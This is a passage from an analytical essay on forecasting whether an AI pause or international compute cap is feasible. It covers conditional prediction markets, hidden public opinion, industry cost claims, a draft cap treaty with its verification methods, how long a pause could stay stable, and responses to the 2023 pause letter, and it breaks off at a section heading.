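| Unfavourable | 90% | 1% | 2% |

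The committee approves the bill in 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 5.9 per cent of all cases. It approves the bill and Congress passes it in 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 2.0 per cent. A perfectly accurate conditional forecast is therefore

2.0 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 34 per cent.

Now imagine that a donor could make the committee approve the bill whatever the climate. The chance of a law would be

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 5.8 per cent.

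The donor who relied on the market would overestimate the chance of success almost sixfold, even though every trader had judged correctly. The 34 per cent estimate is still useful to someone who sees a committee approve the bill without the donor's help, because the approval is a sign that the political climate is favourable.

The same gap can mislead people about pauses by companies. If one leading developer pauses, there may be a high probability that a second will do so within six months, mainly because a frightening accident would make both stop. That forecast would not imply that the second company would also pause if the first did so without such an accident.

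In principle, a committee could close the gap by letting a random draw decide whether to approve a bill, with the market cancelling all other trades. Approval would then no longer depend on the climate, and the price would estimate the effect of approval. Companies can run such experiments on website layouts, but a legislature is unlikely to do so with a ban on training AI models. Forecasters can partly correct for the problem by asking separate questions for each climate, such as "if the committee approves the bill and there has been no major accident". But each added condition makes it less likely that anyone can score the answer.

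### Policies without precedent

*Limits of Prediction*, a 2019 article in the CIA's journal, accepts that individuals and teams can improve their forecasts, but argues that even the most experienced analyst is guessing when predicting a break from the norm, a wholly new development or change over a long period. This is one analyst's opinion rather than a measurement, and it is too pessimistic about long periods, since Tetlock's nuclear specialists beat the base rate over 25 years. But they were forecasting something that several countries had already done. A worldwide AI pause would be new, and the methods differ in what they can contribute to forecasting it.

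| Method | What it can say about a policy without precedent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | What probability and date a group of experts would give, and which conditions they think matter | Whether the assumptions they share are true |
| Bargaining model | How strict a compromise would be, and which actor's change of mind would alter it most | Whether there will be any agreement, and when a shock will come |
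| Structured analogies | How the most similar past disputes ended | Which similarities matter, if no past dispute is close |
| Role-playing | How the parties might respond to each other once they are negotiating | Whether they will ever start |
| Feasibility space | How far the proposal goes beyond the fastest comparable change | Whether somebody is about to set a new record |
| Market or tournament | The current probability of a precisely worded event | Whether a very low figure means 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and what a campaign would change |

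## Why verdicts go wrong and how they change the outcome

Every method of forecasting feasibility depends on estimates of what legislators, companies and voters want. Those estimates can be wrong because people hide their opinions, observers misread them, or the best-informed people have a stake in the answer. A confident forecast can also change what people do, which makes its accuracy hard to judge afterwards.

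### Opinions that people hide

In September 1977 the CIA described Iran as an island of stability and its Shah as very secure. The Shah fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, did not foresee it either. He told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive, and that December his aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa expired. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) collects such mistakes about Iran and about the French and Russian revolutions. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see revolution in Russia.

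Kuran explains these surprises by what he calls preference falsification, which means expressing a view in public that differs from the one you hold in private. People who dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person chooses a side by weighing the social rewards of joining it against the discomfort of pretending. She supports the opposition in public if

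F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of people she expects to support the opposition, and x is her private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). F is the reward for siding with the opposition and f is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest. When S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections switch sides. That raises S again, so a small event can bring down a government that seemed to have everyone's support.

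Some legislators might likewise favour a compute cap in private but oppose it in public because their party's leaders do. A forecaster who counted public statements would then underestimate the cap's chances. But people can also hide their opposition to change. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* investigates this with list experiments in Germany and the United States. In a list experiment, half the respondents see, say, four statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

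Kuran's theory is hard to use in advance, because loyal citizens and frightened ones look much the same before a government falls. Afterwards, people talk openly about their grievances, and Kuran argues that historians then overestimate what anyone could have known. The same hindsight makes the critics of same-sex marriage or the zero option look more careless than they were.

### One person in a hundred

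Even a forecaster who could read everyone's mind might predict the wrong outcome. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

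If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

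In general, let r be the share of people who have joined so far, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The share who have joined at the next step is F(r), so the process stops when F(r) = r. To find that point, a forecaster has to know the whole distribution of thresholds, not just the average. No opinion poll is precise enough to detect one missing person in a hundred.

The model exaggerates the difficulty for large groups. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When people followed their thresholds rigidly, in a quarter of the crowds nearly everyone joined, and in the rest the chain broke down. When people departed from their thresholds at random, about 3 per cent of the time on average, practically everyone joined in every crowd, because sooner or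 later somebody acted without waiting and kept the chain going. But groups of ten remained unpredictable. These results come from artificial agents, and nobody knows how closely real people resemble them.

A joint AI pause would need the participation of closer to ten companies and governments than a hundred. If every developer shared Anthropic's condition that the others verifiably stop too, all of them might be willing to stop, but none would. An observer could easily mistake this for unwillingness. Yet one company going first, or an agreement to stop on the same day, might be enough to start a pause.

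### Opinions that observers misread

Politicians often judge a proposal by what they think their voters will accept. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) tested how accurately politicians judge their voters' views. In October 2014, about 1,800 candidates for American state legislatures, many of them already in office, estimated what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. The researchers compared these estimates with the answers 56,200 people gave to almost identically worded survey questions.

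In 2021, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber put similar questions to the public for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022). They asked 6,119 adults what share of Americans supported four climate policies, and compared the answers with national polls from the same year.

| Policy | Who estimated support | Actual support | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
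| Background checks for all gun sales | State politicians | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | State politicians | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | State politicians | 57% | 50% |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | State politicians | 38% | 50% |
| Solar and wind power on public land | The public | 80% | 43% |
| Carbon tax, with equal cuts in other taxes | The public | 67% | 37% |
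| Green New Deal | The public | 66% | 38% |

The politicians overestimated how conservative their voters were on every issue in the main survey. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats erred in the same direction. The politicians knew which districts were more liberal than others, so they mostly misjudged the overall level of support. In the climate survey, between 79 and 88 per cent of respondents guessed too low on each question. Education hardly helped, as people with a doctorate were off by an average of 27 percentage points and people who had left school without a diploma by 28.

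Politicians outside the United States make the same error. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that 81 per cent overestimated how conservative the public was. But on immigration, Canadian and German politicians thought voters were more liberal than they were. Broockman and Skovron had suggested that American politicians misjudge voters because Republicans contact them more often, but Pilet and colleagues found little support for this explanation in the four countries they studied.

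Part of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how their constituents were spread along it. The drawings implied an error only half as large as the placements did. An AI pause also has no clear position on that scale, so these studies give reason to expect that politicians will misjudge support for a pause, but they don't show in which direction.

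Sceptics can reply that politicians know something that polls don't measure. People give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and a campaign can change minds. In 2016 a proposal to require background checks for private gun sales won only 48 per cent of the vote in Maine and just over 50 per cent in Nevada, though a similar one had won 59 per cent in Washington State two years earlier. Voters in Washington, a strongly Democratic state, also rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, with 41 and 43 per cent in favour. The "mistaken" estimates in the table are closer to most of these results than the polls are. Each vote was on a specific draft, and opponents of the carbon fee spent heavily, so the results don't show that the polls were wrong about what people wanted. But a politician deciding whether to back a bill may reasonably care more about how people vote after a campaign.

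How strongly voters feel also affects whether supporting a proposal wins or loses votes. Suppose 70 per cent of voters support a pause and 30 per cent oppose it, but only 2 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10 per cent of the opponents. A legislator who backs the pause gains 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4 per cent of voters and loses 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent. She would be right to expect a net loss of votes, even if she wrongly believed that most of her voters opposed a pause.

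### Companies with something to lose

The companies that a law would regulate usually know most about whether they could comply, but they also have a reason to say they couldn't. In 1974, after workers had died of a rare liver cancer, American regulators proposed a drastic cut in exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. The industry said it could not comply, and a study it had commissioned warned that plant closures could cost the economy at least $65 billion and eliminate around two million jobs. Companies met the new limit within a few years, at a cost that later estimates put below $300 million. The two figures measure different things, because the larger one assumed plant closures that proved unnecessary.

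People who distrust industry like to cite such cases, but broader counts are less dramatic. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted with actual costs for 28 regulations, most of them American. The predicted total was too high for 14 and too low for only three. However, for ordinary environmental and workplace rules, estimates of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as too low. Totals were too high partly because some companies did not fully comply, which also meant that the public got less benefit than regulators had promised.

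An article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, describes a 2005 White House review of 47 analyses of regulations. Eleven were roughly accurate about the ratio between costs and benefits, 22 put it too high and 14 put it too low. Both counts mostly test forecasts by government agencies, not public claims by companies fighting a rule, so they don't show how often companies are right when they say they cannot comply.

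A company's objection is weak evidence if it would object either way. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rule really is impossible to meet. Companies call such rules impossible 95 per cent of the time when they are and 80 per cent of the time when they are not. After hearing the objection, we should put the chance at

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23 per cent.

If the company instead admits that it could comply, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. An admission against a company's interest, such as DuPont's announcement that it would stop making CFCs, is therefore much more informative. The same reasoning applies to the leading AI developers' claims about what they could measure or verify. But a company might exaggerate how easy a rule would be to follow if it expected the rule to hurt its rivals more than it.

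### Campaigners who expect too much

People who want a proposal adopted have their own reasons to misjudge its feasibility. Pitt expected the Commons to abolish the slave trade, but the next day it voted against abolition. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) summarises research by Alexander Furnas, who found that officials, lobbyists and media figures overestimate how closely the public shares their views. But supporters can also underestimate public support. In the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, even very liberal respondents underestimated support for climate policy by 22 percentage points, and very conservative ones by 33.

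Campaigners also treat endorsements as if they meant adoption was near. In 1972 the US Senate approved the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have put equality of the sexes into the Constitution, by 84 votes to 8. The amendment needed 38 states to ratify it, and 30 had done so by the end of 1973. At that rate it would have succeeded within a year or two, but a well-organised opposition formed, and only 35 states had ratified it when the deadline passed in 1982.

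An endorsement is only one step. Suppose a bill must pass a committee and both chambers, be signed by the president, survive a court challenge and then be enforced. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of these six steps once it has passed the one before, its overall chance is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Endorsements may also be insincere in the way Kuran describes. A politician can praise a popular treaty while hoping somebody else will block it.

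### Verdicts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Verdicts of infeasibility can work the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately favour a compute cap, but each will say so only if she expects at least 40 colleagues to do the same. If a respected analyst convinces them that the cap has almost no support, none of them speaks up. If the analyst convinces them that it has 50 supporters, all 60 do. Either statement then looks like a good forecast, even though the senators' private opinions are the same in both cases.

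Some evidence supports parts of this mechanism. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which one poll of constituents, or a few dozen calls from them, changed how legislators voted. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that low estimates of support for climate policy may be self-fulfilling, because people who think they are in a minority are less willing to discuss the subject. Their survey did not measure how the estimates affected people's behaviour.

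A verdict that a proposal is infeasible can also make it more likely to succeed, by provoking supporters into working harder or persuading opponents that they need not bother. In 1806 the defenders of the British slave trade overlooked a bill that destroyed most of it. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran includes Brexit among recent political surprises. David Cameron, the prime minister, had promised a referendum on leaving the European Union and expected voters to choose to stay. He would have had much less reason to hold the vote if he had thought they were likely to leave.

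These effects make verdicts hard to score. Suppose experts give each of 100 proposals a 2 per cent chance of adoption, but a serious attempt at any of them would succeed 30 per cent of the time. If nobody heard the experts, campaigners would attempt 50 and win 15. Because funders listen to the experts, campaigners attempt only ten and win three, so the adoption rate is 3 per cent, close to the experts' forecast.

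| | Nobody hears the experts | Funders follow the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals attempted | 50 | 10 |
| Proposals adopted | 15 | 3 |
| Experts' Brier score | 0.144 | 0.029 |

In the right-hand column, the experts know no more about politics, but their influence makes their score five times better. The 90 proposals that nobody attempted support the forecast "it will not happen", but they are not evidence for "it would fail if people tried". Only the ten attempts test that second claim, and three of them succeeded, which suggests that it was too pessimistic.

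California's early rules on electric cars show how this can happen. In 1990 the state ordered the largest carmakers to make 2 per cent of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, and 10 per cent by 2003. The carmakers said batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the 1998 target. Zero-emission cars reached about 10 per cent of sales there only around 2021, so the carmakers seem to have been right. But after 1996 they had less reason to improve batteries, so nobody can know how far they would have got under the original rule.

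Sealing forecasts until the deadline would reduce the problem, because people can't be discouraged by a prediction they haven't read. Tetlock could score his experts partly because they gave their estimates to a researcher who had no influence over the events. But people usually ask whether a compute cap is feasible because they want to use the answer, and they couldn't use it if it were sealed.

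### Why effort cannot go to everything

Discouraging verdicts can still be worth heeding. A foundation that declines to fund a campaign makes it less likely to succeed, but this is true of every campaign it declines, and it cannot fund them all. If it dismissed every discouraging verdict as self-fulfilling, it would have no way to choose among them. Some hopeless causes also have no hidden support. Stalin would not have accepted the Baruch Plan even if more Americans had believed in it.

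Failed attempts can also make later ones harder. President Bill Clinton's plan for universal health insurance collapsed in Congress in 1994, and no president made another attempt on that scale until 2009. The commentator Anton Leicht worries about a similar backlash against campaigns for an AI pause. But reformers can also learn from failure. Barack Obama's advisers had seen insurers help defeat Clinton's plan, so they negotiated with the health industry early, and Congress passed their law in 2010. Clinton's failure may have delayed reform but made the next attempt more likely to succeed.

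How much a listener should defer to a verdict also depends on how much the listener can change. In the example of the 60 senators, a junior senator who speaks up alone takes a risk and achieves nothing, so she can treat "it cannot pass" as a fixed fact. A party leader who could bring 40 colleagues with her would be wrong to do so, because her acting would make the verdict false.

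## Limits on computing power

Some claims of infeasibility are mostly technical, such as the claim that nobody could enforce a cap on computing power. Whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster of chips, or tell what a known cluster is doing, does not depend on relations between politicians. Engineers can therefore examine the claim before any government adopts a cap. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is detailed enough for them to do so.

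### How a cap would work

The draft forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than that. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them. A second limit of 10²³ FLOP therefore applies to further training of existing models, which people could keep using but not change much.

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and they would allow only methods on an agreed list. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine, even above the cap.

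To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. The draft covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared data centres and enter them in a register, which they would update every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

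The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. On optimistic assumptions, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a small training run unobserved, but could not break the cap quickly.

In the declared data centres, inspectors would use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun work that operators say they have done. Companies could keep running existing models for their customers. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy any.

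An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee all this, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the draft gives a veto to each of the two countries whose consent it needs most. The response to a violation would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Members could then take other steps to disrupt the forbidden work, which in extreme cases might mean military force, according to *The Closing Window*. These measures might work against a small country, but if the United States or China broke the agreement, the other's most credible response would probably be to resume its own training.

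### Thresholds already in law

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, and supporters of a cap can cite them as precedents. The existing thresholds impose duties on developers but do not ban any training runs.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
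| US executive order (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report the training run and its safety tests to the government |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework |
| Draft agreement | 10²² | The developer needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
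| Draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Nobody may carry out the run |

These laws show that legislators will accept a count of operations as a legal threshold, and that companies can estimate the count for their own models. This answers the objection that compute is too obscure to legislate about. But a company can meet a reporting duty and still release its next model, whereas a cap could stop the company from building that model. The votes for the European and Californian laws are therefore weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on a cap. The American order did not need a vote in Congress and lasted less than 15 months.

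The laws also provide little evidence about whether an international cap could be verified. They rely mainly on developers to count their own operations, and a developer that lies risks a penalty from its own government. Under an international cap, the government itself might lie, with intelligence services and billions of dollars to spend on concealment.

American export controls are a closer precedent in one respect, because they restrict sales of chips above a set level of performance. They cover AI chips and the equipment to make them, and apply to dozens of countries. The United States adopted them to stay ahead of its rivals, whereas a cap would require it to give up some of that lead. Smugglers have also evaded the controls, so some chips are already missing from the sales records that a register would start from.

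### What the ratings of verification methods mean

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of dozens of methods and estimated how long each would take to design and introduce. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means either a very difficult technical project or a method that is especially hard to get politicians to accept. Some of their ratings are:

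| Method | Rating | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that prove their location by exchanging timed signals with known servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Seals and other devices that reveal tampering with a chip | High | 1–5 years |
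| A secure processor sealed in with each AI chip to monitor or restrict it | Medium | 2–5 years |

All the ratings assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide, so a "high" rating does not imply a good chance of success. Someone who thinks that governments will never agree to inspections can therefore accept every rating in the table. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic", describe the ratings as quick estimates and say they have low confidence in most of them. The "low" category is confusing because it includes political resistance, although the scale assumes strong political will.

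The ratings apply to single methods, but a cap needs a combination that works. Counting chips in a declared building is straightforward. Showing that those chips are not part of a large training run is harder, and Scher and Thiergart say that it "appears difficult" overall. They discuss several ways to do it:

- The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors repeat part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. This gives strong evidence, but the inspectors' equipment has to handle the operator's code, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Neither side has built a data centre that the other would trust with it.
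- Inspectors divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, and limit the flow of data between groups. Chips that are training a model together normally have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions in text do not. Inspectors need no access to code, but the limit would also obstruct some legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods might need less data.
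- A secure processor beside each chip records or restricts what the chip does, and the chip destroys itself if anyone opens the casing. Engineers could add such processors to existing chips, but each government would have to believe that the other had not built in a secret weakness.

A low cap leaves inspectors little room for error. If they can account for 95 per cent of the chips' time at a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the other 5 per cent equals 500 chips working continuously. Those chips could do 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. To rule out a violation over a year, the inspectors could leave only about 32 chips' worth of time unexplained, so they would have to account for 99.7 per cent. If they did this by classifying each task from its power use, even a small error rate would be too high.

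Governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. If inspectors can walk through a data centre, count the chips and restrict the cables, the chips don't need built-in monitoring. So one engineer may be right that verification is years away, and another that it could start now, if the first assumes that foreign inspectors won't be allowed in. A government then has to weigh the risk of admitting foreign inspectors against the risk from its rival's next model.

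### Chips that run models but cannot train them

Inspectors would have less to check if many of the chips in use were bad at training. Developers use chips to train models and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer a question or do a task. A chip designed only for inference could run models for customers but be too slow or inefficient for anyone to use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that need early work, and warn that some chips now sold for inference are still useful for training.

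Companies and their customers would resist a cap on computing power much more strongly if it threatened services they already used. Chips that could run those services but could not train a frontier model would reduce this resistance. They would also make inspection easier, because inspectors could largely leave them alone and concentrate on other chips.

Inference-only chips would not remove the need for a register. New designs take more than a year to become a large share of the world's computing power, and the older chips would still exist. Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and then adjusts it based on the results. The attempts are inference, so inference-only chips could do much of the computation while a smaller number of ordinary chips made the adjustments. And if a model is good enough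 to do AI research, running it on inference-only chips could speed up the development of its successor.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The most direct objection to a cap is that a government could keep some chips off the register. How serious this is depends on how many chips it can hide and what it could do with them. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about finding data centres with the chip speed used above, 10¹⁵ operations a second.

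| Hidden H100s | How easily others could find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

By these figures, a government might well break the cap without anyone noticing, since a site with 1,000 chips could do so in less than two weeks. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, because they expect models trained with that much compute, using the algorithms of 2025, to be safe. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times as much, the same site would have to stay secret for three years. Inspectors probably could not catch every violation, as critics say, but the cap might still prevent the most dangerous training runs.

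Scher and Thiergart doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find secret data centres, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 AI chips. They would rather track chips from the few factories that make them, so that a missing shipment can be noticed before anyone installs the chips. This works better for future chips than for the millions already sold.

Better algorithms would erode the safety margin. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of g, the time until a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today needs only 10²⁴ is

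ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years.

The margin would last 4.2 years if g is 3, and 1.1 years if g is 60. At that point, the third column of the table would give the time needed for a dangerous run, and 1,000 hidden chips could train a dangerous model in 12 days. Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters. If the draft's restrictions on research reduced g to 1.3, the margin would last almost 18 years.

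Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. A similar discovery after the agreement took effect could suddenly make the cap too high. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to make such discoveries, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But it is much harder to verify that nobody has made a banned discovery than to count chips.

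Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on the same model, could weaken the rule about cluster size. Governments could respond by registering smaller clusters, limiting the memory of unregistered ones or looking for unusual network traffic, but each response would subject more people to inspection. A cap that at first affected a few companies might eventually cover universities and small businesses, which would give it many more opponents.

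Inspection would also create security risks for governments. Some chips are in military and intelligence sites, and a rival that learns enough about such a site to trust that it is complying may also learn how to attack it. The Baruch Plan raised the same problem. The draft allows lighter physical inspection and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project where inspectors have the least access.

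### How long a cap would stay feasible

*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the four reversible ones are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of will to enforce the rules. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical: better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less compute, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive without human help.

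A dangerous model is hard to eliminate because developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once such a model exists, a limit on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control how people used much smaller clusters.

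If these judgements are right, politicians who reject a cap in 2026 could accept one in 2030, but by then it might no longer work. An adviser who tells a government to wait until a cap is politically realistic should therefore also estimate how long a cap will remain technically possible.

Engineers could develop better ways to monitor chips, which would help. Sealed processors might take two to five years to develop. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress above, the hundredfold safety margin lasts about four years, and at the fastest rate it runs out long before the processors are ready. The two to five years also start only when someone begins the work. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms since a similar estimate more than a year earlier.

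These technical judgements come from three papers that are not fully independent of one another. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the draft agreement and the ratings, and Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, also co-wrote the draft. All three papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They are therefore more persuasive when they admit difficulties than when they are optimistic. A government could test their optimism cheaply by asking one of its agencies to hide a training run on its own territory and another to find it.

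### When a pause gets harder to keep

Even after governments sign an agreement, it can become harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. The follower's capability grows each month by

own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader. It accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but shrinks as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

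Suppose that both countries pause but keep building data centres, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a country that secretly resumed work would have more chips to do it with. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the other country would have to discover the cheating and respond.

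Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a secret programme, in discoveries per month, and w the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). With the values Gan assigns to winning, cooperating and racing, cheating stops being worthwhile when m is at least 0.383 ÷ w. Each country is willing to pay for a rate of at most 0.0556. The agreement can therefore last only while

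w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. At the original cost, an agreement is impossible if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. The finding that time runs out faster as chips accumulate is more reliable than any of the specific durations.

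Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping discovery until it was too late. Gan counts it as deterred because cheating would not benefit it on average. A government that feared human extinction would want better odds. Reducing the cheat's chance of escape to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require m to be ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

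In Gan's model, the time available for a response shrinks as the stock of chips grows. A ban on large training runs would not stop that growth, so there may be reason to limit chips as well. Scher and colleagues would let the executive council restrict how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no country could build up the means to leave the agreement quickly. If the follower's capacity for research stopped growing, its catch-up time in the model would stop falling. But limits on chip production would add chipmakers to the opponents of a cap, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, would have to accept limits set by a council on which it has no seat.

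## Verdicts on an AI pause, checked against events since 2023

Engineers can test whether a compute cap is enforceable before anyone adopts one. Whether companies and governments would accept an AI pause is mostly a political question, and the best test is how they respond to the calls for a pause that campaigners have been making since March 2023.

### The open letter and the replies

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and eventually more than 30,000 others signed the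 letter.

Prominent people in the industry replied within weeks:

- Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote on 29 March that there was no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be terrible policy.
- Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on 31 March that he saw no effective way to do it without governments.
- Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in early April that he did not understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to.
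- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in April that a six-month pause would simply benefit China.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said on 13 April that the letter lacked technical nuance. According to Inc. Russia, he also complained that it did not explain where a pause was needed.

Only the first two are clearly verdicts on whether a pause would be adopted, and both applied only if governments stayed out. Gates raised a doubt about participation but made no forecast. Schmidt objected to the effects of a pause, and his objection would apply even if a pause were easy to arrange. Altman criticised the letter's wording, with some reason. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used for GPT-4, so no outsider could have said which training runs the letter covered.

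Another reason for doubt was that few voters cared much about AI. In a YouGov poll that April, 69 per cent of American adults supported a six-month pause, but hardly anyone named AI when pollsters asked about the country's most important problem.

The general pause did not happen. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, which it intended to rival GPT-4. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so his company could have complied for a while without changing its plans.

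### Were the sceptics too quick?

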